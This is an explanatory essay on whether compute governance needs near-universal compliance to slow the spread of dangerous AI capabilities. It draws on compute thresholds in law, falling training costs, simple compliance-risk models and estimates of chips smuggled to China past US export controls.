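# Does compute governance need near-universal compliance to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading?

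## What the claim says and what counts as compliance

Compute governance means using rules about AI chips to influence which AI systems people build. AI chips are specialised processors, and "compute" is the processing they do. For example, a government might make developers report large training runs, keep a register of chip owners, or block chip sales to a rival country. Supporters hope, among other things, to limit how many people have access to AI with dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or helping someone design a pathogen.

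A common objection to compute governance is that it can work only if nearly everyone complies. A capability that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to create will later cost far less, and anyone who never agreed to hold back can then reproduce it. The objection concerns proliferation, the spread of a capability from the first actor that has it to others, who may rebuild, copy, steal or download it. Whether the objection holds depends a good deal on what counts as compliance and what the rules are for.

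### Chips, training and running a model

A current AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turn an input into an output. During training, a developer feeds the network enormous amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network gets something wrong. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run.

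Answering a request with the finished model takes far less compute than training it, although, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, points out, a popular model may use more compute answering users over its life than it took to train. The weights are a file, and anyone who has it can run a copy on a relatively small number of chips, in a place outsiders will struggle to find. So a regulator who monitors chips can observe training well but will see little of what happens once the weights leave the developer's hands.

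The case for governing chips at all comes mainly from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which finds chips much easier to control than the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. A large training run needs a data centre that is hard to hide because it draws so much power. Whoever holds a chip can deny others access to it, and a chip in use for one job is unavailable for another. Chips can also be counted, and their speed is a published specification. An algorithm has none of these properties. Once someone has downloaded the paper that describes it, further copies cost nothing.

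The chips also come from very few companies. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the most common type of AI chip, at over 90 per cent when they wrote.

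Ownership is only slightly less concentrated than manufacture. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of one Nvidia H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s.

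The 71 per cent figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which tracks who owns chips, but most leading developers rent them. OpenAI and Anthropic own only a small part of the chips they use. Epoch's estimates for China leave out smuggled chips, and the dataset does not record which country a company's chips are in. A regulator who reached an understanding with five American companies could see most of the world's AI compute, but would still have to ask those companies who their customers are.

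The UN board concludes from this concentration that a verification system would need "buy-in from a smaller number of players". This seems to contradict the objection that nearly everyone must comply. They could both be true if the number of players that matter grows from a few to many once a capability no longer needs a giant data centre.

### Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Lawmakers like thresholds because developers can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it begins, and because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter to select models for closer scrutiny, since compute alone is an imprecise guide to how much harm a model could do.

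| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it brings | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ FLOP; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government | Revoked by President Trump on returning to office |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²³ FLOP | Technical documentation, copyright policy | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
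| EU AI Act, upper tier | 10²⁵ FLOP | Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | As above |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports | Enacted |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | As in California | Much as in California | Enacted |

The European dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by its research service, and most of the rest from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. Illinois joined California and New York in July 2026, when its governor signed a similar bill (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The Illinois law goes further by requiring developers to have an outside party evaluate their models. Congress may still override all three states. A bipartisan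 draft, the Great American AI Act, would suspend state laws on model development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

The thresholds cover very different numbers of models. As of May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's estimates and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Developers often don't disclose their training compute, so the true numbers are probably higher. Whether a model crosses a threshold can also depend on what is counted. Most estimates cover only the final run of the first training stage, whereas the EU also includes later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

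These laws, though, forbid little that would limit proliferation. In California or New York, a developer complies by writing and publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents. It can still release the weights of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP for anyone to download. If every developer complied, regulators would learn a lot about who is building what, but capabilities would spread roughly as much as before. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, was closer to compute governance because it also placed duties on the operators of computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

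People who argue about whether compute governance needs near-universal compliance mostly have in mind stricter rules than any in the table, such as a cap on training runs or a ban on building or releasing models with certain capabilities.

### The argument, step by step

Set out as premises, the argument for near-universal compliance runs like this:

1. A capability that only the richest developers can afford today becomes cheap.
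2. Once it is cheap, many actors can build it.
3. Some of them will build it, unless something coordinates them to hold back.
4. One builder is enough to spread it to everyone else.
5. Therefore nearly all the actors able to build it must comply, or the rules fail.

Few people in the field dispute the empirical premise about falling cost. Sastry and colleagues, who favour compute governance, list progress in algorithms and hardware among its main limits.

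Many organisations that could build something harmful don't, because there is no money in it or because they fear the law. But even if each capable actor is unlikely to defect, the chance that at least one will grows with the number of actors. Suppose that each holds back with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that all of them hold back is 77 per cent (0.95⁵) with five actors and 8 per cent with fifty. For a 90 per cent chance that all fifty hold back, each would have to do so with a probability of 99.8 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide, because real actors watch each other, and both restraint and defection can spread among them.

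Most of the disagreement should be about premise 4. One builder is enough to spread a capability if it publishes the weights or guards them so badly that someone steals them. A company that sells access through its own servers can still refuse customers and watch for misuse. An intelligence agency that trains a hacking model and keeps it secret adds one more holder of the capability, which may be dangerous in itself, but doesn't give that capability to every criminal group.

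The usual conclusion is also slightly weaker than the premises support. If one builder really is enough for dangerous capabilities to spread, then *all* capable actors must comply, not nearly all. Near-universal compliance is sufficient only if something else deals with the few who don't comply, for instance if they cannot get enough chips or don't want to share what they build. "All capable actors" could also mean five companies or five thousand, and five could coordinate more easily.

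### The weakest-link problem

Economists have studied this structure for decades under the heading of public goods, things that benefit everybody in a group whether or not they helped to pay. The usual assumption was that contributions simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that they often combine in other ways. If person i contributes xᵢ, the amount X that the group ends up with could be:

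- total effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- weakest link: X = the smallest of the xᵢ
- best shot: X = the largest of the xᵢ

The standard example of a weakest-link problem is a low-lying island where each household builds the stretch of sea wall in front of its own land. If nine households build three metres high and the tenth builds one metre, they have built 93 per cent of the planned wall, but the island floods once the water rises above one metre. Cutting carbon emissions is closer to a total-effort task. If a country responsible for 2 per cent of emissions refuses to take part, the total cut is about 2 per cent smaller. The argument for near-universal compliance amounts to the claim that stopping proliferation is a weakest-link problem, like the sea wall.

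Weakest-link problems are in one way easier than the others. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, and their experiments supported this. A householder who knows that a low wall will flood the whole island, including his own house, has a strong reason to build. This offers little reassurance about AI, because everyone on the island wants to stay dry, whereas a state or company that refuses to give up a capability often wants the capability itself and may gain more from it because others have held back.

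The strict rule may also be too strict. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) describes "weaker-link" goods, for which the smallest contribution matters most but larger ones still add something. AI restraint is plausibly one of these goods. If nine developers out of ten hold back, the tenth can still build the model, but there are fewer sets of weights to steal and fewer companies that might publish them.

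### Three ways to measure compliance

"Near-universal compliance" could mean the share of states that join an agreement (membership), the share of chips that are monitored (coverage), or the share of capable developers that follow the rule (adherence). People switch between these meanings, and the three shares can differ widely.

Suppose the world has 100 states, a million H100-equivalent chips, and ten developers able to train a restricted model. Under a broad treaty, 90 states join, but they own only 300,000 of the chips and host four of the developers. Those four comply and the other six don't. Under a narrow treaty, only five states join, but they own 950,000 of the chips and host nine of the developers, all of whom comply. Under both treaties, inspectors monitor every chip in the member states.

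| | Membership | Coverage | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad treaty | 90% | 30% | 40% |
| Narrow treaty | 5% | 95% | 90% |

The narrow treaty does far more than the broad one, although the broad one would sound more impressive. High coverage does not guarantee adherence, because inspectors who count chips without checking what runs on them may miss a forbidden training run, even in a data centre they visit every month.

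How much non-compliance a rule can tolerate depends on how much compute the dangerous capability needs, and that amount falls over time. The percentages therefore can't show whether the narrow treaty is good enough. The one holdout has 50,000 chips. Suppose each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for an H100 in training. If the capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the holdout can finish the training run in about 58 days, so 95 per cent coverage delays it by only that long. If the capability takes 10²⁸ FLOP, the same run lasts about sixteen years, and the holdout would need many more chips or a much better algorithm to make the attempt worthwhile.

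### Three aims, and what each one needs

The compliance requirement is strictest when the aim is to permanently prevent a capability from spreading. Every actor has to comply, or something else has to stop those that don't, and this has to remain true as the number of capable actors grows. Even if the chance that someone stops complying is only 2 per cent each year, the chance of getting through fifty years without a breach is 36 per cent.

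Delaying the spread of a capability is a more modest aim than stopping it, and depends instead on how soon the most capable holdout can develop that capability. Under the narrow treaty above, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take the holdout about nineteen months, compared with two months for a developer with ten times as many chips. Signing up twenty more states without large data centres would not change that time, but signing up the holdout's government might. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* makes the hopeful case that careful developers at the frontier can give others time to prepare defences before a capability proliferates, but if nobody prepares, the delay only postpones the same harm by nineteen months.

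Keeping a lead needs the least compliance. A country that wants its own developers to stay ahead of a rival's doesn't need the rival's agreement. It needs the few companies that make advanced chips or chipmaking machines to stop selling to the rival, and most other buyers not to pass them on. Some leakage is tolerable, because a rival with a few smuggled chips is still behind. But a lead doesn't limit what the rival can eventually do. If a country stayed two years ahead for a decade, its rival would still acquire each dangerous capability two years later.

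## How an AI capability becomes cheap, and how that changes the compliance needed

Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper each year for two reasons. Chips perform more operations per dollar, and better algorithms and data reach the same performance with fewer operations. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of how this spreads capabilities. If an actor spends i dollars on training compute, gets b operations for the money and ends up with a model of performance p, then:

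- hardware price performance: b = h(i)
- algorithmic efficiency: p = a(b)
- the two combined: p = a(h(i))

Both functions improve over time, so the same money buys more performance. Performance here means a technical score, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word. Capabilities are what the model can do in practice, and Pilz and colleagues assume a model gains a capability once its performance passes some level.

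Their main historical example is image recognition. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a model that could classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 per cent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. They report that the price performance of AI hardware doubled about every two years, and that the compute needed for that accuracy halved every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year, or 160 over four years, which roughly accounts for the actual drop of about 200-fold.

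Language models have become cheaper in the same way. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 Google chips for a week, which cost about $43,000, and at first withheld the full version for fear of misuse. In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model that scores slightly higher than GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests, using eight H100s for three hours at a cost of about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

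### The access effect and the performance effect

Cheaper training has two effects in the model. A given capability costs less, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more capability, so the largest spenders develop more capable systems (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three actors: a large investor who wants to push the frontier, a company that trains models for its own products, and an individual or small research group. At first, none of them can build "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first, then the company, and eventually the individual or small group. By then, the large investor has advanced well beyond X.

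Their diagram has no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose X costs $1 billion to train today, and a large investor can spend $1 billion, a company $10 million and an individual $10,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a threefold yearly gain from algorithms and a 1.3-fold gain from hardware, which together cut costs by a factor of 3.9 a year. At that rate, the company can afford X after about 3.4 years and the individual after about 8.5. By then, the large investor's $1 billion buys training that would have cost $100 billion and $100 trillion, respectively, at the start. The large investor therefore keeps its full lead, even though the other two can now also train X.

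A company worried about its competitors cares mostly about its lead, but for proliferation the absolute level of capability often matters more. Someone whose model can help design a pathogen is no less dangerous because OpenAI has a better model. The lead helps if the leaders use it for defence. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time between a capability's first appearance and its wider spread a "critical period". During that time, a leading developer could, for instance, find and report software flaws before others can use weaker models to exploit them.

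This works badly for offence-dominant capabilities, which help attackers more than defenders when both have them. Even an excellent model of proteins may not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model designed. It also works less well where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so leaders gain almost nothing from further progress and everyone else catches up. If a dangerous capability has such a ceiling, the leaders' remaining advantage is that they can run more copies.

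The simple model assumes that every actor's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains, and that actors can use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions later in the paper, and more recent evidence is also relevant to them.

Spending has not stayed constant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Leaders therefore pull further ahead than the model predicts.

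Efficiency gains also don't reach everyone equally. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025, using a regression to separate the effect of training compute on test scores from the effects of release date and developer. Progress shared across the field made compute 7.5 times as effective over the period. But the most efficient developer got about 61 times as much out of its compute as small developers typically did, and even models from the same company could differ about 40-fold in efficiency. Many of the methods behind these gains are proprietary, which slows the access effect.

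In the same regression, the access effect is strongest for modest capabilities. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance, so no developer got there with little compute. For a modest fixed score, the compute required fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and relied on outside estimates for many of the largest proprietary models. Their main results held when they dropped those estimates.

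The compliance needed depends on how old a capability is. A rule about this year's most advanced capability has to bind only a handful of companies, but three years later it has to bind many more to keep the same capability contained. A cap on training would make this worse in one respect, because it would stop the leaders from moving ahead while better algorithms continued to bring everyone else up to the cap.

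### How fast the compute requirement falls

How soon more actors can develop a capability depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and estimates of that rate vary widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If it falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ FLOP after ln(100)/ln(r) years.

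| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time until one H100 could do the training in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 years | 8.2 years |
| 10× | 2.0 years | 3.9 years |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

Karpathy paid $3 an hour for each H100. At that price, and at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $210 million and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2 million. The smaller run would take a thousand H100s about a month. Many companies, universities and criminal groups could afford $2 million, even if most of them lack the staff to carry out such a run.

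The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, which covered models from 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for the least compute used to reach that level. The median line shows the compute needed falling 16-fold per year, and a weighted average shows it falling 60-fold. Its forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. Barnett also works at MIRI, whose researchers have drafted a treaty to restrict AI training.

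Such lines are often fitted to only a few points, because developers rarely disclose their training compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho gives an absurd example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Taken at face value, that implies a yearly improvement of 5¹², or 244 million-fold. Estimates still vary widely with more elaborate statistics. Ho reports that three methods used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gave central estimates of 6-, 10- and 20-fold a year. His own best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pooled four estimates and got about 2.5-fold.

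Distillation accounts for some of the high figures. A developer who distils a model trains it on the outputs of a larger one, and researchers usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute. Distillation does save compute for a developer trying to catch up, but it requires access to a more capable model. If no developer published such a model or sold access to it, followers would probably face one of the slower rates. The fastest estimates therefore depend partly on access that a strict regime would try to prevent.

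Some algorithms help large developers more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data together accounted for 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, and both help more in larger training runs. For small runs, they put the total gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at less than 100-fold, whereas an earlier estimate for the field was 22,000-fold.

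If this is right, the last column of the table is too alarming, because progress measured on large runs won't carry over fully to a single chip. The GPT-2 figures fit this. Costs fell 2.5-fold a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. If hardware contributed a factor of 1.3, software contributed only about 1.9. But the evidence is thin. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated the results to runs a hundred thousand times larger.

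Governments could also try to slow algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight compute caps would slow it dramatically. Barnett concludes that a government wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some AI research as well as chips. Researchers' compliance would then matter too.

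### Four costs, and which of them chip rules affect

So far, "cheap" has meant cheap to train. But someone who wants a dangerous capability may not have to train anything, so it helps to separate four costs.

| Cost | What it takes | Effect of compute governance |
|---|---|---|
| Building the capability first | Research, failed experiments, and a run on tens of thousands of chips | Strong |
| Rebuilding it | A training run with better-known methods, cheaper each year | Strong at first, then weaker |
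| Copying the weights | About a terabyte of storage and a network connection | Almost none |
| Running the model | A few chips for one copy, many for mass use | Weak for one copy, stronger for thousands |

The first developer of a capability has to fund the experiments that fail. Whoever rebuilds it avoids much of that expense and knows from the start that it can be done. Rebuilding is cheaper still for an actor who starts with someone else's published model. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A few dangerous models may also need so little compute to train that chip rules never affect them.

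The calculation about algorithmic progress doesn't matter if a developer publishes a model's weights or a thief takes them, because nobody then has to wait four years, or even one, for training costs to fall. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, by Barnett's figures, and a connection of one gigabit per second transfers that in a little over two hours. Only security and rules about release can prevent this kind of copying. It is also hard to undo, because, as Barnett points out, a state that deleted a dangerous model could hardly prove to others that no copies remained.

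Running the model takes so few chips that a regulator who wanted to control individual copies would have to track very small clusters. The compute needed per answer is also falling. Tadepalli's preferred estimate implies a fall of about 3.2-fold a year on a test of graduate-level science questions, excluding hardware improvements.

An attacker who wants to run ten thousand copies of a model at once still needs a data centre or a large cloud account. Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check who their customers are and shut down models that are causing harm. These measures would do more against a campaign that attacks thousands of firms at once than against someone who needs a few correct answers about a pathogen.

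### How many actors can stay outside

The claim that nearly everyone must comply can now be made more exact. Suppose N actors are able to build a capability. A share c of them comply with a rule against spreading it, and never break it. Each of the others has a chance q of spreading it over the period in question, independently of the rest. There are (1 − c)N actors outside the rule, so the chance that nobody spreads the capability is:

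P(no spread) = (1 − q)^((1 − c)N)

If q is 10 per cent, the risk of the capability spreading is 19 per cent with two actors outside (1 − 0.9²) and 27 per cent with three. If governments will tolerate a 20 per cent risk, about two actors can stay outside, whether there are ten capable actors or a thousand. The exact solution is 2.1 outsiders, so the complying share of the N capable actors must be at least 1 − 2.1/N.

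| Capable actors (N) | Share that must comply (c) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 79% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows q. But for any fixed q and tolerance for risk, the number of permissible holdouts does not change as the number of capable actors grows.

N, the number of capable actors, is hard to estimate. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 81 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 165 would exceed 10²⁵. One developer may train several of these models, so the number of actors will be smaller. But counting models above a fixed threshold misses everyone who reaches the same capability with less compute. Suppose, as a guess, that the number of actors who can build a capability grows tenfold whenever the compute it needs falls tenfold. Ten capable actors at 10²⁶ FLOP would become a thousand at 10²⁴, and the required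 compliance would rise from 79 to 99.8 per cent. The compute needed would fall that far in 4.2 years at the slow rate of algorithmic progress and in 1.1 years at the fast one.

The value of q matters as much as N. If q is 1 per cent, 22 actors in a group of a hundred can stay outside, so 78 per cent compliance is enough. If q is 50 per cent, even one holdout is too many. The risk also grows over time, so two holdouts who each have a 10 per cent chance *per year* of spreading the capability produce a 65 per cent risk over five years.

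Real holdouts would also differ in how likely they are to let their models spread. If twenty intelligence agencies guard their models closely and each has a 1 per cent chance of a leak, the total risk is 18 per cent, which is within the limit. A single company whose business is publishing weights exceeds that limit, so a negotiator would reduce the risk more by winning over that company than by winning over all twenty agencies. The actors least willing to sign are likely to be the ones with the highest q, so an average taken over all capable actors would underestimate the risk from the holdouts.

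The assumption that developers act independently is also doubtful. If ten developers outside the agreement all follow the orders of one government, they may all publish or all refrain, and the risk is 10 per cent instead of 65. Acting together therefore lowers the risk from a fixed set of holdouts. But if the actors who comply also copy each other, one prominent defection could persuade others to leave, and c would fall just when it needed to rise.

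The formula also omits deterrence. Barnett thinks that diplomacy, economic pressure or threats of force might keep a few non-complying states in check. If such pressure halved q to 5 per cent, four actors could stay outside instead of two. But governments can watch and threaten only a limited number of targets, so pressure that works on three states will not work on three hundred small companies, and q for those companies would not fall.

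The assumption that developers who comply never spread anything is more troubling. Suppose each complying developer has a 1 per cent chance of having its weights stolen. If there are ten capable developers and all comply, the risk of at least one theft is about 10 per cent. With a hundred, it is 63 per cent, far above the 20 per cent limit. With enough capable developers, even universal compliance can't keep the risk below the limit unless security is nearly perfect.

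Besides persuading capable actors to comply, governments can limit how many there are by denying them chips. An actor who cannot get enough chips to build the capability does not count towards N, whatever its intentions. This approach depends on the compliance of chip manufacturers, sellers and cloud companies, who are far fewer than their customers. But the number of chips needed falls by the same factor as the compute needed for training, and chip controls can't keep an existing model's weights from anyone who already has the hardware to run it.

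### Spreading a capability with good intentions

q can be high even when no one is malicious. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want the best outcome, where any one member can take a step that affects everyone. For example, a team of scientists might accidentally create a dangerous virus and disagree about whether to publish. Each member estimates, with some error, whether the step would do more good than harm. If they all act on their own estimates, the most optimistic member decides for the group.

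Suppose publishing would do net harm, and each scientist has a 15 per cent chance of mistakenly concluding the opposite and publishing. If five scientists decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 56 per cent, and with ten it is 80 per cent. These figures come from the compliance formula with c set to zero and q set to the chance of an honest mistake.

The proposed remedy is for each member to give weight to the others' judgment, for example by following a majority vote. A developer considering whether to publish a model's weights could ask whether most other developers with the same evidence would do so. This costs far less than inspections, but it has no effect on a holdout who understands the danger and wants to sell the capability anyway. It can also make a group too cautious by preventing a release that would have helped defenders more than attackers.

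When q does come from honest error, governments can lower it without signing up anyone new. If a developer tests a model and finds it can break into well-defended networks, sharing the result lets other developers correct their estimates before deciding whether to release a similar model.

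## US chip export controls and how much computing power leaks past them

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. This is the largest attempt so far to deny compute to an actor that could build frontier models and has not agreed to limit its AI development. Nobody expected China to agree to the controls, so compliance here means that the companies that make, sell and rent out chips follow American rules, and that other governments don't obstruct those rules.

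### What the controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the original chip export rule on 7 October 2022 and revised it a year later. It has since tightened the rules, loosened them and tightened them again. Most of the history below comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

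| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | The rule covers more chips, and Chinese companies' sites abroad | Tighter |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, also needs a licence | Tighter |
| April 2025 | So does the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules | Tighter |
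| July 2025 | Washington lifts the H20 restriction, and Beijing then restricts H20 imports itself | Looser on paper |
| January 2026 | Officials consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Data centres need a licence to rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and exporters need one for five more countries | Tighter |

The original rule defined a restricted chip partly by the speed of its connections to other chips. According to the National Law Review, the 2023 revision dropped that test, so fast chips with slow connections were no longer exempt. The much broader AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide, but the Trump administration never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

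The controls depend on only a few governments. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, a late stage of manufacture, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on Epoch AI's trade data. The Netherlands matters because of ASML's lithography machines. The latest rule covers five countries where the Commerce Department sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on: Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tougher chip licensing. China has no reason to help, and reselling a controlled chip there is legal.

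### Estimating the leak

Nobody keeps a count of smuggled chips, so Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways, one based on diversion from the legitimate supply chain and the other on resale in China. The two estimates should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave that supply chain and somebody in China has to acquire it.

To estimate diversion, the researchers added up the allegations in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters more and rests on less evidence. They guessed that about a quarter of diversion is detected, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Their median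 estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The resale estimate is the number of sellers in China multiplied by the number of chips each handled, plus an allowance for buyers who bypassed the market. It assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate is 700,000 chips.

Combining the two methods gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. About three-quarters of that total arrived in 2025. The combined interval is narrower than either method's own because averaging lets errors cancel out. The narrower interval is justified only if the errors are independent, but both methods rely partly on the same press reports and may count some of the same chips.

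Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of the alleged diversion. One concerns servers made by the American company Supermicro, and the other Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that seems to have far fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. No court has ruled on either. Without them, the documented total would be about 30,000.

Earlier estimates are broadly similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch adapted the CNAS method for its resale estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be.

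### Three per cent of the world, a third of China

The leak is much larger relative to China's legal supply of chips than to the world's stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, which implies a world stock of about 20 million at the end of 2025. China had obtained roughly 1.2 million by buying them legally or making them itself.

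| Estimate | Smuggled (H100-equivalents) | Share of world stock | Share of China's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 1.5% | 19% |
| Median | 660,000 | 3.3% | 35% |
| High | 1,600,000 | 8% | 57% |

At the median, smuggling diverted about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute to China, which was a third of China's total. If s is the compute a country smuggles in and L is the compute it gets by other means, both as shares of the world stock, smuggling supplies s/(s + L) of its compute. When L is small, even a small s makes up a large part of the total.

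The formula also means that a high smuggled share is poor evidence that controls have failed. If the United States had cut China's other supply from 6 to 2 per cent of the world stock and smuggling had stayed the same, the smuggled share would have risen from 35 to 62 per cent, even though China would have had much less compute. In practice, smuggling would probably have increased, since tighter rules make it more profitable. During the three months or so when the H20 was restricted, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China, according to the Financial Times.

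### Trade data, prosecutions and Huang's testimony

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares the two countries' customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, it would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents. But trade statistics often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, for example because one country records where a product was made and the other where it was shipped. The difference also can't simply be added to Epoch's total, which may already include some of the same chips.

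Direct searches of records find far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025, and said this almost certainly understated the true volume. The $13.4 million is about half a per cent of the value alleged in the Supermicro case alone.

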